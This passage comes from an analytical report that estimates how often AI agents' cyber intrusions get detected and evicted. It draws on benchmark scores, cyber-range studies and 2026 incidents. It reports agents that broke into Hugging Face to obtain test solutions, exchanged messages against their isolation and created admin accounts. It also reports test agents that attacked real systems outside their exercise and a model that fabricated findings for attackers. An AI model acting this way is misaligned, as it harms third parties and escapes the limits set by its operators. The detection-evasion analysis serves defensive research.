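Most tests of AI agents include nobody who could disconnect a machine or reset a password. An agent's score mainly shows whether it can eventually complete each step, given the retries and budget the testers allow. The score depends on s and r, while f stays close to zero.

### How METR rated its tasks for irreversible mistakes

In its 2025 time-horizon study, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work "messier" than a benchmark. One was whether the task allowed irreversible mistakes. To judge this, METR asked whether a worker at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would be more than 20% likely to make a mistake in the first half of their working time that permanently lowered their score. Other properties covered tasks that an agent can't easily reset, environments that change on their own,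 and opponents who exploit poor play.

METR's average task had 3.2 of the 16 properties, and none had more than eight. METR acknowledged that very few of its tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks make it more expensive to measure how long people take. The pump intrusion would have at least eight of the properties: it is a realistic job, the login system limits guesses, nobody can reset the network, mistakes can be irreversible, the network changes while the agent works, the agent often can't tell whether it caused a change, defenders exploit its errors, and it has to search for information. An intrusion is therefore at or beyond the edge of what METR measured.

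Each extra property was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. That figure is based on the total messiness score, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from irreversible mistakes. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation between tasks, and METR had picked properties that it expected to trouble AI agents. In one small experiment, METR scrambled the file names in a search task. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, because the reworded instructions stopped it from searching for a name that didn't appear in the files.

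Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. The criticism is fair if the scores are to be applied to real work, although those models are now well out of date. METR also found that agents were improving at a similar pace on both halves. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in each. But mistakes are rarely penalized in these tasks, so the trend can't show whether agents are getting better at avoiding irrecoverable ones.

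Some of the progress came from better use of retries. METR's contractors reviewed failed runs and found that repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by o1. An agent that stops repeating itself recovers from more of the errors that allow a retry, which lengthens its time horizon. It would probably also lock fewer accounts, but it might crash just as many services.

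METR has since added tasks, and in January 2026 it warned that a time horizon doesn't show how long an AI can work unsupervised (METR, 2026). The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a March update, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty. An estimate based on a time horizon may therefore be several times too high or too low, even before accounting for irrecoverable errors.

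### Scores on the UK's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network built for training or testing attackers and defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of 10. The agents started with access to the network. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize agents for actions that would have raised an alert.

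Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's ability. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as six successes to three would still occur about 37% of the time.

As with a time horizon, the 60% success rate works better as a separate factor, multiplied by the chance of avoiding irrecoverable errors. Spread over 32 steps, it implies a failure rate of 1.6% per step, but that figure is a poor estimate of f because nothing in the range could evict the agent.

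| f/s at every step | Chance of no irrecoverable error in 32 steps | Multiplied by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.03 | 39% | 23% |
| 0.083, as in the 20-step example | 8% | 5% |

The same test result is therefore consistent with a chance anywhere from better than even to one in 20, depending on a quantity the test didn't measure. The products may be slightly too low, because successful runs often take few attempts, which gives the agent fewer chances to make a fatal error.

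AISI's latest result is for Zero Energy, a much harder range. It has stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planned route to the goal. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem.

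GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which is strong evidence that it can do this reliably. But a model with a true success rate of 78% would also get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The software could hinder the agent, but nobody would investigate an alert or remove the agent. The result therefore shows that these automated defences didn't stop the models, but not how often a person reading the alerts would have stopped them.

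Zorz lists other ways the test differed from a real intrusion. The simulated network was small, with no real users and no cloud login services, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Some of these differences made the task easier, but AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

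According to AISI, the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. Such experiments often fail. In Zero Energy, a failed experiment wasted only time and money, but on a live machine in a defended network, each one could crash something or leave a trace.

The models were also slow. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Suppose each had set off an alert near the start that was certain to lead to eviction, and defenders took 24 hours on average to respond. By the race formula in the previous section, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had a 53% chance of finishing its median run before eviction, and GPT-6 Astra a 17% chance. If the average response time were two weeks, the chances would have been 96% and 88%. If it were one hour, both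 would have been practically zero. Two models with perfect scores on the range could therefore have very different chances against defenders who respond in about a day.

The gap between models also depends on the test. The security company Irregular has a set of end-to-end attack scenarios in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on them of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%. Zero Energy evidently required something that only the newer model could do, so neither comparison shows how much better that model is at intrusions in general.

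### Getting stuck with nobody watching

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, examined where agents got stuck in a small company network. The network had no active defender and no penalty for detection, so a defender's actions can't explain a low score. Six models attempted two scenarios, sometimes with an expert's list of subtasks and sometimes with their own plan.

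The agents had most trouble getting and using credentials and moving to other machines. In the harder scenario, no agent with the expert's list reached the last three of the ten subtasks, which covered retrieving a protected file and removing traces of the intrusion. Lohrasbi and colleagues selected the best run for each combination of model and scenario, so a typical run would have gone worse. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are about a year old, and newer ones would probably get further.

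The agents' false conclusions are more likely to carry over to a defended network. After each attempt, a second copy of the same model checked whether the subtask had succeeded. Another model then rated how cautious those checks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checks that reported failure scored 0.92, while those that reported success scored only 0.70. If an agent wrongly treats a password as working, it carries on and fails later, possibly on several machines. That wastes time in an undefended test range, but it could lock an account on a company's network. However, the ratings came from a single model, and no person checked them.

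Lohrasbi and colleagues also distinguish real adaptation from repetition. They count a new attempt as repetition if the agent changes its tool or the wording of its command but keeps the assumption that caused the failure. Such an attempt has almost no chance of success but still carries the full risk of an irrecoverable error.

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same system, blamed frequent failures on fragile commands, unstable machines and errors in handling credentials. In one scenario, the agent's first subtask was to switch off the security monitoring on a machine. Many real companies would get an alert at that point, but in the study the agent went on to the second subtask.

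*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University in Shanghai, includes some networks where mistakes matter more. It has eight ranges with 156 internal machines, plus 15 web applications for testing the first break-in. Some of the ranges contain decoys and software that blocks attacks, and the design allows for an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. Many machines have no useful flaw, so an agent can't assume that every machine can be broken into.

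The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With more concrete hints from the testers, it completed 46.3%. Hints wouldn't have protected it from a defender, so many of its failures must have come from not knowing what to do. The agents also triggered decoys and left warning signs, though they sometimes got past the blocking software by altering their attacks. The headline score combines all of these, so two agents that both scored 31.7% could differ greatly in how many decoys they touched. Touching a decoy can be far more dangerous for an intruder than a failed exploit.

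### AI attackers against AI defenders

By mid-2026, several groups were arguing that tests without active defenders were becoming too easy. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, gave Claude Code a set of hacking challenges that had defeated most people working with chatbots from August 2025. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warned that such tests cost much more to build and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

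In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues first had an AI agent attack each test network unopposed. They then added a defending agent that could tighten security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small practice network, 6 machines | 100% of the targets | 0%, with the best defensive set-up |
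| Larger practice network, 30 machines | 100% of the targets | 0%, with the best defensive set-up |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | None |
| Company scenario, defended by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, or about six |
| Company scenario, defended by the smaller model alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |

In the company scenario, the Opus defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. That delay might save a company whose human staff arrive in the morning, but it wouldn't protect one that relies on the defending agent alone.

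A report that gave only the time to detection would have ranked the smaller defender above Opus 4.6, because it noticed the attacker ten times faster in the company scenario. Yet the attacker took just as many machines as with no defender. The smaller defender had failed to replace stolen credentials and had locked itself out, so it failed at the removal step of the chain described in the previous section.

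These results can't be converted directly into f, because the defenders both tightened security and cut off intruders they spotted. Tightening security lowers s by making a step harder or impossible, while cutting off an intruder raises f. An attacker that gets nowhere in a well-secured network may never have made an irrecoverable error. One set-up on the practice networks also gave a single defending agent full control of every machine, which few real security teams have.

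Two months later, several of the same researchers ran a larger set of contests on the company and military networks (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-backed hacking groups against a defender running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and each contest lasted about six hours in all.

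In all ten runs on the company network, the attacker compromised between two and 12 machines. In eight of those runs, the attacker also took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control them. In all ten runs on the military network, the defender won or the two sides reached a stalemate. The choice of hacking group or defender did not change the outcome.

The 20 runs are closer to two results, one for each network, than to 20 separate ones. Five attackers, two defenders and two networks make 20 combinations, so each seems to have been run only once. If the two networks had been similar, the results might all have gone the same way. The runs are good evidence that the network matters a great deal, but they provide very little evidence about what share of real networks are like the company one.

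It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed to the military result. Balassone and colleagues report that an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 cumulative hours to take that whole network, compared with four hours for the company network. In the June contests, the attacker had about five and a half hours. It might not have got far in that time even without a defender, and the study has no undefended runs of the same length for comparison. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have changed anything, because attackers on the military network had run out of workable routes and were repeatedly scanning the same machines. That is plausible for these agents, but an attacker with a different plan, or a new copy of the agent with no memory of the first one's assumptions, might have found another route.

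The study's definition of success also affects how to apply its results. A run counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the system that governs logins or spread to at least three machines. An attacker who wanted one particular file could do either and still fail.

Most of the researchers in both studies work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking software and the alias2-mini model. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company and military networks. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders matter and that such ranges are a good way to test them. However, they published their own model's failure in the company scenario, which is some reason to trust them. Tests by independent teams on other networks would still add more than further runs by the same group.

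### Whether agents hold back

An agent could make fewer irrecoverable errors by recognising which actions it can't undo and taking more care with them. Tests of intrusion agents rarely measure this, so the best evidence comes from agents doing ordinary work.

Most errors there are harmless, and the agent can try again. The results of the audit by Rahman and colleagues work out to roughly two irreversible unsafe actions per 100 runs, so nearly all mistakes left the agent able to continue. But at that rate, a company that gave agents 1,000 such tasks a week would see about 19 of these actions, and some could be as bad as the deletion of PocketOS's production database and its backups.

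That audit also found that agents seldom acknowledge the risk before taking an unsafe action. Another example is the defending agent that locked itself out while doing a job much like ordinary system administration. These two agents needed no hostile intent to cause damage, because they either did not know that an action was final or were not in the habit of asking first.

Agents may also misjudge the limits of a task, as happened in a serious case during AISI's own testing. The institute ran seven models 122 times to compare two ranges, and in a small number of those runs the agents used their internet access to act against real people and systems outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of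 its work around the start of October. An agent that can't tell a practice target from a real one, or doesn't act on the difference, is unlikely to be reliable at recognising irreversible actions.

An irreversible action differs from an irrecoverable error. PocketOS's agent permanently harmed its employer by deleting a database, but the same deletion might not hurt an intruder unless it needed the data or the outage led someone to investigate. A quiet login with a decoy account destroys nothing but may still end an intrusion. The rate of destructive mistakes in office work is therefore a poor substitute for f, even if both come from the same lack of caution.

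Agents may also be careless in tests because caution does not improve their scores. In an undefended range, an agent that takes ten noisy shortcuts gets the same score as one that takes none, and often gets it sooner. When Happe and Cito told an agent to avoid lockouts, it made some effort to do so. A well-instructed agent might therefore have a lower f in a real network than its behaviour in a range suggests. However, the imitation hacking groups in the June study ranged from aggressive to extremely stealthy, and the stealthy ones did no better on the military network. Each group had so few runs that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from stealth.

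### What a better test would record

A better test would report how often an agent succeeds on its first attempt at a network it has never seen. Many benchmarks also publish the best of several runs, which is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do. But an agent that succeeds in 30% of single runs will succeed at least once in three independent runs about 66% of the time. An intruder benefits from the higher rate only if it has three similar targets or can return to the same one after being evicted. For the same reason, tests should count the first attempt at each exploit or login within a run separately from later attempts.

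The damage an agent causes should also last as long as it plausibly would in a real company. A crashed service should stay down until something in the simulated company would plausibly restart it, and account lockouts should follow a realistic policy. Between runs, however, the testers need to restore everything. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Leftovers can also hurt an agent. Prinos and Brush found that old alerts made their defensive software quicker to react.

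Testers could count the irrecoverable errors per step in each run and record the level of loss each one caused. This doesn't always require a live defender. AISI could have experienced analysts go through the records from an undefended range and mark every action that would have crashed a service, locked an account or raised an alert. Suppose a successful run would have raised 12 alerts. At the pump company, each alert has a 6% chance of leading to eviction (a 20% chance of investigation, then 50% for recognition and 60% for removal). If the alerts were independent and the defenders had enough time, the agent would have had only a 48% chance of getting through. The count would be approximate, since a real defender's response changes what the agent does next, but it would be inexpensive and would help testers tell whether an agent succeeded through care or luck.

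When a test includes a live defender, the most useful measurement is the time from the first alert to eviction, together with what the attacker did in between. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for AI defenders, includes a score that falls as the attacker gains access, so a defender that stops the attacker at once scores higher than one that waits ten minutes. The score also deducts up to 20% for disrupting machines where the attacker isn't present. Without a deduction like this, a defender could win by switching everything off, and the test would produce a value of f that no company could reach while still operating.

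BlueSTAR compares each score with a run in which nobody defends. The June contests should have included such a run, with the same time limit. A further set of runs, in which the defender tightens security beforehand but doesn't respond to the attack, would show how much of the attacker's failure came from a lower s and how much from a higher f.

Testing on varied networks matters more than repeating runs on one network. Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed machines and switched the simulated employees on or off across 134 episodes, but every episode used a version of the same network. For realism, AISI instead had models look for weak settings in a staging copy of its own research platform, and they found several real problems. Companies could do the same with copies of their own networks and their own security staff on duty. One run at each of ten such companies would reveal more about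 the spread of f than 100 runs on a single range.

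## Mistakes and detection in real intrusions run by AI

If every action carried the same 2.7% chance of eviction as the scan, half of all intruders at the pump company would be evicted after about 25 actions. In several real intrusions in 2026, AI agents took hundreds or thousands of actions, many of which failed, and still reached valuable systems.

### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and, without being asked, broke into the company's systems to get them. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, in about 6,280 clusters, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of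 about 163 an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
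| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from tests like theirs, so they probably got at least part of what they were looking for before Hugging Face removed them.

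Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed. None of these failures ended the intrusion. In one case, access controls blocked an agent that tried to list more of a cluster and read its secrets, but other agents with different credentials did read secrets. Agents also proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change never became part of the company's software.

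One reason is the number of agents. In an independent investigation, METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200, which were supposed to be isolated but had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is only about 25 recovered actions per agent, although the logs may be incomplete. If one agent reached a dead end, others could continue with the credentials and notes it had shared. The group could therefore recover from an error that stopped one agent, much as a spare foothold raised the odds in the 20-step example.

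The agents also seem to have taken some care to avoid damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to its cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is more encouraging for an attacker than the audit by Rahman and colleagues, in which agents hardly ever acknowledged the risk of an unsafe action. But the cloud service can still record a dry-run request, so agents' care to avoid damage may not extend to avoiding detection.

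### How Hugging Face noticed, and what the agents lost

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it found the intrusion by correlating several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The section on noise describes how weak signs add up in this way. The agents already had administrator-level access by the time Hugging Face found the intrusion.

The timing may have helped the agents. About two thirds of the recovered actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". One of the improvements it lists as made afterwards is that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests but doesn't prove that an alert waited over the weekend. If so, an average response time for the whole week would have given a poor estimate of the agents' chances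 that Saturday.

To evict the agents, Hugging Face closed the route they had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. Its staff used AI to analyse the attack in hours rather than days, but they first had to switch models because the commercial ones they tried refused to process the attackers' commands. Those models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Similar refusals could slow the response at other companies that don't have a suitable model ready.

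The agents had lost access to the target, but the campaign wasn't over, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its models were responsible. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and on 25 July it ended all use of the model behind most of the attack. The agents were therefore shut down by their own operator about a week after their eviction, whereas a criminal group would have had no reason to shut down its agents.

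Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about the agents but did not act on it. A server outage then exposed the agents and cut off their access, but they found another route within days. An estimator who counted the outage as the end of the campaign would have been wrong. This also supports estimating L, the chance that a crash causes a lasting loss, separately for each level.

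### Risk per action or risk per hour

The Hugging Face case gives a rough check on the chance of eviction per action. Investigators recovered 12,699 actions that the agents took from 11 to 13 July. For the agents to have even odds of lasting that long, the chance would have to be about one in 18,000. Many of those actions took place outside Hugging Face's systems, but even if only a tenth left traces there, the figure would be about one in 1,800, compared with one in 37 for the pump company's scan.

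The figure for the scan could still be right, because most of an agent's actions are probably much quieter than a scan of a whole network. Reading a file on a machine the agent already controls, for example, may raise no alert. A single eviction also gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about one fortieth of the estimate to more than five times the estimate.

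But speed also means that risk doesn't grow in proportion to the number of actions. If nobody opens an alert until Monday, an agent that takes 10,000 actions over the weekend has as much time as one that takes 100. The more active agent leaves more evidence, which makes an investigation more likely to succeed, but the investigation may still come too late. Multiplying a risk per action by thousands of actions would wrongly predict almost certain failure. A better estimate for a fast agent would use the number of separate alerts it will cause, the chance that each leads to eviction, and the number of hours the agent needs after the first alert.

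Dividing one eviction by 17,600 actions does not give f for a step, because a step such as getting administrator access may take hundreds of actions.

### Failures followed by new attempts

In October 2026, the cloud security company Wiz described three intrusions that showed signs of AI agents at work. *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, summarises Wiz's findings.

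| Where the intruders got in | Time | Activity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server for building AI applications | 24 hours | 99 scripts | A script checked API keys incorrectly, and a later one fixed the error |
| A company's internet gateway | 4.5 hours | 602 distinct steps along 12 lines of attack | Requests failed, and the tools tried other routes |
| A service used by an AI agent | 21 hours | More than 150 scripts | Attempts to get into a database failed |

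The intruders gained something in at least two of these cases. They used the first server to attack dozens of similar ones. In the third case, they stole cloud credentials and spread to several containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Investigators noticed traces such as detailed comments in the scripts, many temporary files and the agents' corrections of their own mistakes. Antipov gives no times for the first alert or any eviction, so it is unclear what the intruders lost, or when.

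The 602 steps were closer to single actions than to steps as the calculations use the term, because few intrusions require an intruder to achieve 602 separate things. The agents took one about every 27 seconds, so a failed attempt can take very little time. In the earlier example, the clumsy agent needed 154 attempts to complete an intrusion and the more skilled one needed 31. At this pace, the clumsy agent would finish in about 69 minutes and the skilled one in about 14.

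How much those extra 55 minutes matter depends on how quickly the defenders respond. Suppose each agent sets off an alert at the start that is certain to lead to eviction. If the response takes 24 hours on average, the race formula gives the clumsy agent a 95% chance of finishing first and the skilled one 99%. If it takes one hour on average, the chances are 32% and 79%. Retryable failures therefore matter mainly when defenders are fast, though this calculation doesn't include the effect of the extra traces they leave.

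The 12 lines of attack also gave the agents alternatives if one failed. Hugging Face's staff similarly told Fortune that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

Other evidence also suggests that agents save attackers time. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case, reported by the security company Sygnia, in which a lone attacker using AI took 72 hours to complete a cloud intrusion that would otherwise have taken weeks. If "weeks" means three weeks, and defenders take an average of two weeks to respond to an early alert, the attacker's chance of finishing first rises from 22% to 81%. The 72 hours were observed, but "weeks" is a judgement about how long a person would have needed without AI.

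CyberInsider describes an even shorter operation from Google's September 2026 report on misuse of AI. A financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential theft campaign in less than six hours. That time covers only the building and launch, so it shouldn't be used as the time an intrusion needs to reach its goal. Google also found agentic systems that could troubleshoot their own failures.

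### Noisy attackers that still got in

Wiz's later work shows more directly that noise need not stop an attacker. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that tried to enter more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026. Its operator used a framework like ARTEX, a free program for running AI agents in attacks. The agents in such campaigns guess passwords across many accounts and probe every service they can find. They even put words like "pentest" in the names of accounts and files they create.

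In one organisation, the agents got in with stolen credentials, copied secrets and private code, and gained full administrator control of a cluster. Many of their other attempts to get a foothold failed. McCarthy and Ramati report that Wiz's detection rules caught the activity, as did its monitoring software inside the cluster. The agents still took control, so either nobody acted on the alerts or nobody acted quickly enough to evict them first.

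Other companies report similar findings. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools on several kinds of system and left distinctive traces. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google's November 2026 report also found that the new tools give up stealth for speed. This may be sensible for attackers who have many targets and face slow defenders.

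Responses may also be getting slower. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's incident response team have tripled, in line with heavy demand across the industry. A company that has to wait for outside help responds more slowly than it planned. An estimate based on response times from 2025 could therefore understate an attacker's chances during a wave of attacks.

Noise can still harm the attacker in ways that a single victim wouldn't see. Wiz connected attacks on different organisations partly because the agents numbered their tasks in one continuing sequence. ARTEX's control page was open to anyone on the internet by default, and many operators never locked it down. In one case, Wiz could study both sides of an attack because the operator's logs had leaked. Mistakes like these might expose a whole campaign, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent gets evicted from one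 network.

Attackers also failed often at the point of entry. The makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that Google found most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker who uses one without testing it will usually waste an attempt, and may crash the target or raise an alert. Such exploits lower s at the entry step, but we can't infer f from their number.

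Google also counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the software's makers knew about them, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If AI is making such flaws easier to find, losing an exploit is a smaller setback than it was for the attackers who targeted Lockheed Martin in 2009. The increase alone doesn't prove that AI is having this effect, since defenders may also have got better at noticing attacks.

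### How much of the work people did

Caution or skill credited to an agent may have come from its operator. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Otto goes further and calls Google's case the first attack run by AI from end to end, with no human involved. Exploitation gets an intruder in, but the pump company's agent still had most of its work to do at that point.

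The tools in Google's case included scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but a person may have chosen when to run them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published two weeks earlier, calls recent intrusions "highly-automated", which leaves room for some human direction. The safest reading is that AI found and exploited flaws unattended, while the evidence that it ran whole intrusions for these attackers is weaker. Wiz's three October cases also varied in autonomy, and some of the evidence was indirect, as Antipov notes.

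The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest case of one without human direction, because OpenAI had not intended any attack. But it is unusual because the main model was an unreleased research system trained for persistence and teamwork, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. A typical attacker in July 2026 would not have had access to such a model.

An older case shows how people could make up for an agent's mistakes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the most important decisions. The report describes thousands of requests, often several per second, but gives no total number of actions.

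Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Dos Santos later saw the same kind of error on a practice network, where models labelled credentials as valid without testing them.

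Such a false success can cause lockouts and alerts if the agent tries the credential on several machines, but it is only a retryable error if a person checks the credential first. Estimators should therefore not apply f from a supervised campaign to an agent working alone, although newer models may need less checking than Claude did in 2025.

Anthropic detected the attackers' activity in this case in mid-September 2025, banned their accounts over the following ten days and notified the affected organisations. Losing access to the model would have interrupted even intrusions that the victims had not noticed. An attacker who relies on a hosted model therefore faces a risk that care inside the victim's network cannot remove, but one who runs a model on their own computers avoids it.

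### Which intrusions become public

All these cases became public because somebody discovered them and chose to publish. An agent that stayed hidden, stole data and left would not appear among them. The public cases therefore make AI attackers look easier to detect than they are, and also noisier, because noise often leads investigators to a case. Wiz used labels and task numbers to link attacks to one operator, so it would find it harder to recognise an agent that left no such labels. Investigators might even attribute that agent's work to a person.

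Public cases are also biased in the other direction, toward intrusions that reach valuable systems, because a company that blocks an agent at its first login attempt has little to announce. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 intrusions. Defenders stop 700 of them within an hour, and 1% of those become public. Another 200 reach valuable systems before anyone discovers them, and 20% of those become public. The last 100 also reach valuable systems, but nobody ever discovers them. The public would know of 47 cases, of which 40, or 85%, reached valuable systems. The true share is 30%.

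These numbers are invented, and the real share of failures that go unreported could be much higher or lower. But we can't work out the attackers' success rate from published cases unless we know how many attempts are left out. Published cases can show that something is possible, such as an intrusion surviving thousands of failed actions, and so rule out an estimate that treats it as practically impossible.

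The logs are also easy to misread. Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions came mainly from the agents' own logs, which its staff found on a machine outside the company that the agents had used as a base. The staff matched those actions with the company's records and used an AI model to decipher much of the material that the agents had encrypted. Analysts could see very little of this while the intrusion was under way. The total measures how active the agents were, not how many alerts they raised, so we can't use it to calculate what share of alerts defenders ignored.

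Poorly defended companies may be overrepresented too. A campaign that tries many organisations will get furthest where the defences are weakest, and those intrusions produce the most striking reports. The type of company also matters. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026 alone. These companies attract attackers because stolen access can be used to run AI models at someone else's expense. Their experience may not apply to a different kind of business, such as a maker of industrial pumps.

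Even within this group, the intrusions varied in length. According to updates to the list, unauthorised activity at Brev, a service owned by Nvidia, ran from 4 to 20 October, and an incident at another platform, Chainstack, ran from 29 to 31 October. Neither company had published the attackers' methods at the time, so outsiders couldn't confirm that agents were responsible. By 23 November, vendors had disclosed another 20 related incidents, according to McCarthy and Ramati.

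Hugging Face is less affected by this selection of weak targets, because the agents went there to look for their test solutions and the company had AI-assisted detection that worked. But it is only one company. Wiz, Google and Palo Alto Networks (where Dekel and Fakterman work) sell security products and gain from attention to AI attacks. Wiz describes Google's threat researchers as internal partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

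Security companies could improve the record by reporting every suspected AI intrusion they saw in a given month, including those that failed at the first step, with the times of entry, first alert, first human response and eviction. They could do this without naming victims or describing the attackers' methods. Even 100 such cases would be more useful for estimating f than another detailed account of one successful intrusion.

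## Estimates for one target, many targets and a takeover

Published cases can't provide a success rate, so estimating one means combining separate inputs, and the right way to combine them depends on what the attacker wants. An agent that is almost certain to succeed for a criminal who will take any victim can be almost certain to fail for an attacker who must breach ten particular targets.

### Any one target or all of them

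Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success against each company, as in the 20-step example. If a criminal needs to breach only one of 20 companies, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, because the agent would have to fail at all 20. If the attacker needs to breach all of 10 particular companies, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

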